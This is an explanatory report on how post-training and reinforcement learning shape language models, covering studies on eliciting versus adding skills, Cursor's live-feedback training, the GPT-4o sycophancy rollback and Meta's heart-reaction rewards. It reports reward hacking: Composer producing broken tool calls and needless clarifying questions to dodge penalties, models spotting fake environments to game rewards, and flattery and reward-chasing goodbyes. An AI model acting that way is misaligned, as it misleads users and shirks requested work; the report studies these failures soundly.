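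The base could have guessed some of its correct AIME answers. They are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easiest to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. The base had at least one valid solution to five of six problems, setting aside an ambiguous seventh, and the trained model had at least one to four of six. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because code has to pass a set of tests.

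Post-training may still be able to add skills through distillation. In the same study, a Qwen model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at every value of $k$ tested. Distillation gives the model worked solutions that it might never have produced itself, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning depends on the model producing one.

### What counts as out of reach

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes one argument that post-training only brings out what the base model can already do. According to this argument, reinforcement learning can't extend the model's abilities because it never introduces token choices from outside the base model's distribution. The survey also covers researchers who think that new kinds of task and enough training time can lead to new solutions.

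The argument about token choices is weak because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so nearly every correct solution is already "in the distribution". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce the right answer, given an astronomical number of tries, but they point out that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which researchers can realistically run. That is a reasonable cutoff, but it makes the limit of a base model's ability depend on how many attempts are allowed. A model that goes from one success in a million attempts to one in two has, for practical purposes, gained an ability.

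Improvements can multiply in this way when a task has several steps. Suppose a repair takes five steps and the base gets each right 20% of the time. It completes the repair with probability $0.2^5$, or about once in 3,100 attempts, so its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts (pass@128) is 4%. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 59% of the time and its pass@128 is nearly 100%, even though the base could already do each step some of the time.

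Reinforcement learning on the five-step repair alone would probably fail, because only 0.5% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Two-step repairs are easier to learn from because the base completes them 4% of the time, so nearly half of the groups contain a success. A developer could start with the short repairs and move to the long ones as the steps become reliable.

### Training at the edge of competence

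The replies to Yue and colleagues mostly concern which problems the model trains on and for how long. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and a different Yue, 2025) describes ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) as improving performance on synthetic reasoning tasks that its starting model handled badly. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which are so common in the pretraining corpus that reinforcement learning may have had little to add.

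Experiments on existing models are hard to interpret because researchers usually don't know exactly what those models saw in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. They set the difficulty by the number of operations needed, which ranged from two to ten in pretraining. They then applied reinforcement learning to separate copies, using problems from a different range of difficulty for each. They counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

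On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the model trained on. This matches the earlier crossovers, since the base already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. But the base could only occasionally solve some of the problems with 11 to 14 operations, and training on these raised pass@128 on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base had almost never solved. The gains reached up to 42%.

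Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend selecting problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves.

They also tested whether a model could transfer its reasoning to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. When it made up 1%, all of it the simplest two-operation problems, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. On harder problems, correct solutions more often differed in structure from those in the familiar setting, so the model wasn't merely copying old solutions with the nouns changed.

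These are tiny models doing one kind of arithmetic, and the percentages won't carry over to a commercial assistant. But the experiment does show that both camps can be right about their own results. Reinforcement learning combined operations that the base knew into procedures that the base almost never completed. Those procedures count as new skills if a skill is a procedure that a model can carry out reliably on new cases, but not if its parts must also be new. When the model had no exposure to the operations, reinforcement learning achieved nothing.

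Continued pretraining can supply the missing parts without a new base model. Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning alone with a mixture of extra next-token training and reinforcement learning, at about equal total compute. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. The mixture did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest problems. Performance on those problems improved most when reinforcement learning got the larger share of the budget, while a small share gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

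### Larger models and smaller interventions

Most of these studies used small models because reinforcement learning is expensive. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model directly with reinforcement learning, using no human-written reasoning examples. They describe an early "discovery" phase, which expanded the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, which made it more reliable within that range. If this order is typical, a study's conclusion could depend on when in training the researchers test the model.

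Tang and colleagues also say that the discovery phase unlocks "dormant pathways", which is close to the elicitation camp's view. Their clearer result is that the trillion-parameter model learned from fewer examples and reached a higher level than a version with 104 billion parameters. In their experiments, more reinforcement learning on the smaller model did not make up for its smaller base.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated where a trained model's advantage over its base lay. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics side by side on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and the base model generated the rest. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

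| What wrote the answer | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base's own favourite token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening, recovered about a third of the improvement. Taking 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered nine tenths. This is good evidence for elicitation, since the base model still wrote almost all of each successful solution. "Alright" presumably leads the base model into a careful style of working that was already in its training data.

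The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% still meant about 250 interventions by the trained model in each answer, and every one affected what the base wrote next. The base couldn't find those decisions alone. Using its own most likely tokens gave only a small part of the benefit, and fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" didn't reproduce it. Nor did power sampling, which makes the base's likely outputs even likelier without training, although it had helped on easier problems. Reinforcement learning had taught the model where to make certain choices, though the base could continue from them.

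The combination also kept some of the base's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may be a side effect of how reinforcement learning changes the other 96% of tokens, and developers might be able to avoid some of it.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Staying close to the base limits what reinforcement learning can discover but also protects what the model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks.

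At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in performance on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict the forgetting from how far the model's responses on the new task had drifted from the original model's. They measured drift by KL divergence, which the penalty in preference training is meant to keep small. A curve based on drift alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment that they could run to completion.

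In that experiment, the model sees a handwritten digit and may give any even digit as its answer if the digit is even. Suppose that, shown a 4, it starts by answering "8" 40% of the time, "4" 10% of the time, and an odd digit the other half. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, but the model produces "8" more often, so ideally it ends at 80% "8" and 20% "4". Fine-tuning on labels that all happen to be "4" moves it to 100% "4". Both models are now always right. Using the KL formula from preference training, the drift is

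$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=0.69$$

for the first, and $\ln(1/0.1)=2.30$ for the second. Fine-tuning moved the model more than three times as far because the labels took no account of how it already preferred to answer.

How much a model forgets depends more on the labels it is trained on than on the training algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the image model on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. A developer who uses fine-tuning in a refresh can therefore reduce forgetting by choosing example responses that resemble what the current model would write.

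A small difference in forgetting could become large if a developer refreshes the same base many times. Suppose each refresh lowers a model's score on older tasks by 2%. After ten refreshes, the score would have fallen by about 18%. With a 0.2% drop each time, it would have fallen by only about 2%. These numbers are invented, and the experiments tested single updates, not a long series. But because small drifts in the same direction could accumulate, it would make sense to compare each release with a much older checkpoint as well as its immediate predecessor.

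A refresh that causes less forgetting can still lose some abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues looked at scores on unrelated benchmarks, while Yue and colleagues looked for rare solutions to the kind of problems the model was training on. A refresh could leave the benchmark scores unchanged and still remove the one successful attempt in 200 that a later refresh would have needed to learn from. This is a reason to start some refreshes from the original base, or at least to keep it.

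### What OpenAI's record can and can't separate

Commercial models provide a much larger but far less controlled test than any of these experiments. GPT-5.2's base model predicted OpenAI's test code about as well as GPT-4's base model had nearly three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, up from GPT-4's 125.8, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The uncertainty in GPT-5.2's score is a few points either way. thezvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models.

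Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer using these techniques could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had needed $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI warns that it worked from limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark.

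Post-training can evidently make a model much more capable even when its base's log-perplexity improves little. That record is still consistent with both views. GPT-4's base might already have been able to solve many of the problems that GPT-5.2 solves, if someone had sampled enough attempts and picked out the good ones, or reinforcement learning might have built procedures that GPT-4's base would never have completed. To find out, OpenAI could give the old base thousands of attempts at problems that GPT-5.2 solves in one, but it hasn't published such a test.

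The base also changed in those years. GPT-4o had a new base, and later models had newer training data. Two bases can score the same on OpenAI's code but differ in how much worked reasoning their training data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that this difference strongly affects what reinforcement learning can do. Reasoning models also use much more computation on each answer, so some of the improvement comes from applying more computation to skills the model already had.

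The mathematics results of 2026 look like evidence that the base matters. According to Pachocki, as reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After upgrading to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Nobody had managed this with the earlier bases, despite all the post-training OpenAI had done on them.

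But the upgrade may have brought new post-training along with the better base, and Pachocki's account doesn't separate the two. Even if the old base could never have produced those results, the new one might not have produced them without reinforcement learning. A proper comparison would give both bases the same post-training and the same problems. *Ring-Zero* comes close with its two sizes of model, and the better base did raise the ceiling. But the paper didn't test whether the large base could have reached that ceiling without reinforcement learning.

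Overall, the evidence suggests that post-training can combine and strengthen abilities that the base has only in a weak form, which can produce skills that nobody could have got from the base in practice. There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning alone can supply a component ability that the base lacks.

### One attempt or a thousand

When users say a model has a new skill, they mostly mean that it now does reliably what it used to do rarely. Someone who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug gets one answer, or perhaps three. In the example with ten bugs, they would much rather have the model that fixes six of them 90% of the time than the one that fixes each of the ten 5% of the time. A correct fix somewhere in the base's first hundred attempts doesn't help them, because they'd have to read through the attempts to find it.

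The exception is work that can be checked quickly and reliably. If a program can test a thousand candidate repairs overnight, or verify a thousand proofs, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is already useful. A refresh that raises first-attempt accuracy but narrows the range of solutions could make such a system worse.

The dispute affects which problems a developer should try to fix with a post-training update. For example, the assistant sometimes runs the tests before reporting success, so reinforcement learning has something to reward. Deployment logs are a good place to look for similar tasks. If a user retried four times before getting a working answer, the task is probably near the edge of the model's competence.

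Suppose users want help with a company's private programming language, which appeared nowhere in pretraining. If the model fails in all of a thousand attempts, rewarding success won't help, because there are no successes to reward. The developer would have to provide documentation, break the work into easier tasks, or add examples from people or a stronger model. Continued pretraining could teach the language's basic operations, and reinforcement learning could then teach the model to combine them. If the model still can't do the work, the remaining option is a better base model.

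## What have frequent updates learned from users, and what has gone wrong?

The fastest documented updates come from Cursor, a code editor whose developer trains its own models on programmers' reactions to them. The developer has released new checkpoints several times a day, while OpenAI and Meta have usually taken weeks or months between updates. Regardless of how often they were updated, the models have mostly learned how to behave. The worst failures came from rewards that measured something slightly different from what users needed.

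### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Bad suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wanted the model to show fewer of them. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

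$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so training favours showing the suggestion in those cases and showing nothing otherwise. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

Cursor then updates the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right],$$

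where $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is what the model did and $R$ is the reward. If every reward were the same, this would average to zero, just as it does when a model trains on its own unselected responses. The programmers' choices supply the information. The formula holds only if the current model chose the actions, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new checkpoint and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

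The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they used to accept 25 out of 100, they would now accept 25 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a change in behaviour, with the model holding back bad suggestions.

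The rate at which users accept suggestions is an imperfect target. GitHub originally tried to maximise this rate for its Copilot assistant, then realised that doing so could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

RLinf, an open-source project, has reproduced the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the model's average score on code completions rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. No programmers took part. Another language model supplied the rewards and also graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect that model's way of scoring.

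### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor updates it from live use.

Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model, and software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, converts the reactions into rewards, and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts the next round. Each round takes about five hours.

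Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which Jackson and colleagues say copy a programmer's computer well but the programmer much less well. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and will try tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

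But Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulation. Cassano says the company teaches the model to reason and use tools there first, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback on it.

### Why the data must be fresh and the batches large

When a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug, Cursor gets one attempt and one reaction. In simulation, Cursor could run 16 or 128 attempts at the same bug and compare them to see how hard it was. Without that comparison, a bad reaction may mean Composer did poorly or just that the bug was hard.

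Suppose half of all tasks are easy and satisfy users 95% of the time, while the other half are hard and satisfy them 45% of the time. Overall satisfaction is 70%, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference between easy and hard tasks accounts for 0.0625 of this variance, or 30%. That part is noise, because it reflects task difficulty rather than response quality, and users' moods and habits add more. Averaging over more sessions reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many sessions, so Cursor needs very large batches before an update does any good.

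Fresh data matters partly because of the formula above, since reweighting older responses works badly for sessions as long as Composer's. Jackson and colleagues also warn that old data makes it easier to push a behaviour too far, presumably because it still includes complaints that an update has already dealt with.

To get this fresh data, Cursor has to wait during live training for users to react to the current checkpoint, and Cassano says the GPUs sit idle for long periods. In simulation, Cursor keeps them busy by training on attempts from slightly outdated weights, which loses a little accuracy but saves a lot of time. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, points out that strange responses in live training also go to customers, whereas in simulation they waste some GPU time.

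### What changed for Composer's users

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

These improvements are modest. If 80% of edits had survived before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82%. Cursor reports the results itself, without sample sizes or margins of error, but it has enough traffic to measure such small effects. If 10% of sessions had originally contained a dissatisfied follow-up, a standard test would need about 140,000 sessions per version to reliably detect a relative drop of 3.13%.

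All three figures measure behaviour or skill. They don't directly measure whether Composer learned new facts, though knowledge could affect them indirectly, since programmers probably won't keep an edit that calls a function by its old name. Cassano makes a similar distinction, saying that Composer learns about code libraries during continued pretraining, and learns to use its tools and write correct code during reinforcement learning.

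### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so training never penalized broken calls. Composer began producing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. A genuine attempt then earns $2p-1$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. Training therefore made genuine attempts less likely on hard tasks, which left more probability for broken calls.

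Reinforcement learning would favour these calls whether or not the model intended anything, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, and a genuine attempt can't score lower.

The other loophole was that Composer couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write, because part of the reward depended on its edits. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more of them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to keep the editing rate stable.

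Tab's reward is deliberately zero when the model makes no suggestion, which makes sense because the user didn't ask for one. But someone who gives Composer a task wants it done, so the model shouldn't be able to avoid a penalty by putting off the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model finds it harder to get away with cheating in live training, because real users are trying to get things done and will object. Each attempted cheat then works like a bug report. This is plausible when the model asks needless questions, which annoy people, although Cursor found that problem by watching the editing rate. The argument is weaker when users can't tell that the model has failed, or when they like what it is doing wrong.

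### When users can't see the failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns every night from users who may be polite or uninformed. The experiments used simulated users and small Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, then at night trained a small add-on to its weights on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study included 127 such runs, some simulating a whole year.

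In a shopping test, the simulated users knew whether they had got the right product, but many were polite when they hadn't. One judge, a separate model that read the users' reactions, counted polite resignation as approval. Three of its five runs collapsed after one night of training on these misjudged failures. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to models trained on the true outcomes. But by day 60 they were doing no better than models that judged their own work, because clear verdicts were too scarce to learn much from.

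In a customer-service test, customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know whether the model had done what they asked. A judge used their reactions to decide which attempts to accept. It read the reactions correctly, so a better judge of reactions wouldn't have helped. In 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

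These models are far smaller than Composer, and the failure rates depend on how Kongsilp simulated the users. But a programmer who accepts code with a hidden bug is in a similar position to those customers. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A bug that appears the following week would come too late to affect the reward.

### The update that users liked

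OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that "subtle changes" made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. But the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

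Separate tests could miss this. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main score and a predicted user rating. A frank answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on the rating, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the rating has weight $w$, the frank answer earns $0.8-0.3w$ and the flattering one earns $0.6+0.3w$, so the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds one third. Two changes that each added 0.2 to the weight would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would make training favour flattery.

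OpenAI's other checks didn't stop the release either. The model did well in offline tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That test relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so it was likely to miss the same problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

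OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said in its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release even if the A/B results were good.

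This kind of testing is harder to do when updates come as often as Cursor's. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a week-long A/B test would span more than 30 checkpoints, and experts would have little time to try each one. Cursor therefore has to rely on automatic tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

### Spreading and reversing an error

Fast updates can spread an error widely before anyone understands it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o, and the rollout took only two days. But OpenAI still had the previous weights, so it could restore them without more training. In June 2025, it also withdrew a new checkpoint of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after release. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but automated monitoring detected more flagged content.

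A developer can reverse an update quickly only if it notices the problem, and the reversal can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice. GPT-4o's sycophancy was obvious within days, but a slight tendency to agree with users' business plans might take months to show up in any measurement. By then the developer may have trained several more versions with the same reward.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, to improve security and alignment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It held back its largest planned run until 28 August for the same reasons (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It did not announce a general halt to pretraining, which suggests that a developer can pause post-training updates without stopping pretraining.

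### What a heart reaction teaches

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update and didn't publish an experiment that separated them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study, provides cleaner evidence about rewards from user reactions. It used the heart that people can leave on a response from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

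Researchers trained a reward model to predict which responses users would give a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the heart prediction a different weight in each. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
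| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The moderate version's result is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%.

The extra goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

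Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, while response length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, so training on its reward would be a bad way to correct a model's factual errors.

Cheerfulness can still be an improvement for some users. The reward model was also useful for predicting users' reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users left hearts, so Meta could use it to estimate how a new version would affect that rate before releasing it. Han and colleagues recommend combining the reward model with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

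### Slower updates with more human judgement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower loop for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks.

For each version, Meta takes a varied sample of recent conversations and removes material that fails its privacy and safety filters. Trained annotators compare alternative responses, rewrite poor ones and mark needless refusals. Meta uses their judgements to train reward models and then a new chat model. It tests the new model offline and then in a seven-day A/B test.

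Users' reactions have a smaller role here than annotators' judgements. Nie and colleagues found the reactions too noisy to be the main reward, even after extensive filtering. They tried predicting several reactions, including hearts, thumbs-down ratings and written complaints, but used only predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions helped them choose examples for fine-tuning.

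Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how deeply they engaged. Over the project, the models went from following instructions 59.2% of the time to 84.8%, and they broke character instructions less often. Engagement is a questionable measure of benefit, because people may spend longer with a character for reasons that aren't good for them. The improvement in following instructions is easier to count as progress.

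Most of OpenAI's recent updates have also dealt with tone and style. OpenAI says a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback about tone, relevance and conversational flow. Another update less than two weeks later reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In May, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant cut down on overly long answers and bullet points. OpenAI doesn't specify how it used the feedback in training.

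### Learning from what users write back

Ratings leave out most of what users say. For example, a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer and gets a full sentence may reply that they wanted only one word. That reply contains much more information than a thumbs-down. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) introduces a way to train on such replies without ratings or a separate reward model.

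Their method shows the model the original request together with the user's later reply, and calculates how likely each token of the original response would have been if the model had known about the reply. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ without the reply and $q_i$ with it, its score is

$$A_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose the model originally gave a word in the unwanted sentence a probability of 60%, but gives it only 3% after seeing the complaint. The score is $\ln(0.03/0.6)$, or about −3, so training makes that word less likely. If the word "yes" is as probable as before, training leaves it alone. A complaint can therefore show which parts of a response were wrong, while a thumbs-down penalises the whole response.

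They trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations between people and older versions of ChatGPT. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| What the test measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for its answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Hard prompts (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 |
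| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The improvements are small but consistent, and the method worked even though other models had written the responses, which is encouraging. Results for the 4-billion-parameter version were more mixed. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 8.2 points, but it did 1.2 points worse on hard prompts, and its score on the knowledge test barely changed.

Users' replies can contain facts, but this method may not teach them well. Suppose a programmer replies with the new name of the renamed function. Given this reply, the model assigns the old name a much lower probability, so training discourages the model from using it. But the version Kleine Buening and colleagues tested adjusts only the probabilities of tokens in the original response, which didn't contain the new name. The model would learn to avoid the old name without directly learning the new one.

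## What carries over when the base model is replaced?

Whatever GPT-4o and Composer learned from their users went into the weights of particular base models. A new base model starts from random weights, so it has none of that learning. The developer has to teach the new model again from saved materials, or find a way to copy what the old model learned.

### Why old weight changes don't fit

A refresh changes many weights by small amounts, and each change works only with the weights around it. Composer's training infrastructure relies on this. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dzhulgakov says that the full model is about a terabyte and that training produces a new copy every five to ten minutes. Cursor and Fireworks send data centres around the world only the differences from the last copy, which can be 20 times smaller than the full model. A data centre can add these differences to the last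 copy to get exactly the new model, but adding them to some other model would produce nonsense.

Even two bases that behave identically can store that behaviour in different places. Suppose a tiny network sets answer length using two internal units, one that responds to complex questions and one that responds to impatient users. Base A weights complexity at 2 and impatience at −1, or (2, −1). After complaints about long answers, a refresh changes the weights to (2, −3), a difference of (0, −2).

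Base B has learned the same rule with the units in the opposite order, so its weights are (−1, 2). Adding (0, −2) gives (−1, 0). Base B no longer responds to complexity, and its response to impatience is unchanged. The correct result would have been (−3, 2).

Ten units in a layer can be arranged in 3.6 million different orders without changing what the network does. Commercial models have thousands of units per layer, and nothing makes two separate pretraining runs settle on the same order, or even on the same units. The new base may also be a different size. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and its V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, so their weights can't be matched one to one.

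### What the developer still has

Most of the material behind the old updates doesn't depend on any one model, so the developer can use it again.

| What the developer keeps | How it can use this on the new base | What it may have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | Have the new model answer them | Grade the new answers |
| Preference data | Train a reward model, or use the comparisons directly | Collect comparisons that cover the new model's own faults |
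| Graders | Score the new model's attempts | Check for loopholes the old model never found |
| Training environments | Set the same tasks | Replace tasks that have become too easy |
| Written rules for behaviour | Turn them into grading criteria or example responses | Train the new model to follow them |
| Tests | Compare the new model with the old one | Add harder tests |

A model learns little from tasks it finds easy. If the new base model solves a task 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no failures, and comparing the attempts within those groups gives the model nothing to learn from.

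*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, describes how DeepSeek reused much of this. The company built the new pretraining corpus on V3's, adapted the post-training pipeline from V3.2, and kept many of the reinforcement learning settings close to the old ones. Its practice tasks can also be used with any base model. They run in sandboxes, isolated computers where a model can safely execute code, and one cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

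DeepSeek did change how it grades work that a program can't easily check. It replaced separate reward models that output a single score with the model being trained, which now judges responses against written criteria. DeepSeek trains this judging along with the model's other abilities. The criteria can carry over to another base model, but the skill of applying them is in the weights, so a new base has to learn it again.

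Some lessons from deployment are stored in the reward code, such as Cursor's rule that Composer's broken tool calls count as failures. If Cursor keeps that rule, it will apply to a new base model from the first day of training. The new model would have to learn the resulting habit again, but Cursor wouldn't have to rediscover the loophole that the rule closes.

Instructions in a prompt are even easier to move, because the developer can give them to the new model. Cassano says Cursor trains Composer to use its tools so well that it should work without a prompt. Training works better than a prompt for tools whose behaviour is hard to describe, but Cursor has to repeat it whenever it changes the base model.

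### Using older models as teachers

Distillation can transfer behaviour that nobody wrote down, because the teacher is the old model. The two models don't need matching weights, as long as both can assign probabilities to the same text.

In on-policy distillation, the new model writes a response and the teacher calculates what probabilities it would have given at each token. Suppose the new model starts its answers with "Certainly" half the time, while the old one has learned from users to do so only 5% of the time. Treating every other opening as one option, the divergence between them is

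$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.95}=0.83.$$

Training reduces this number, so the new model learns to open its answers more like the old one. The teacher gives a signal like this at every token.

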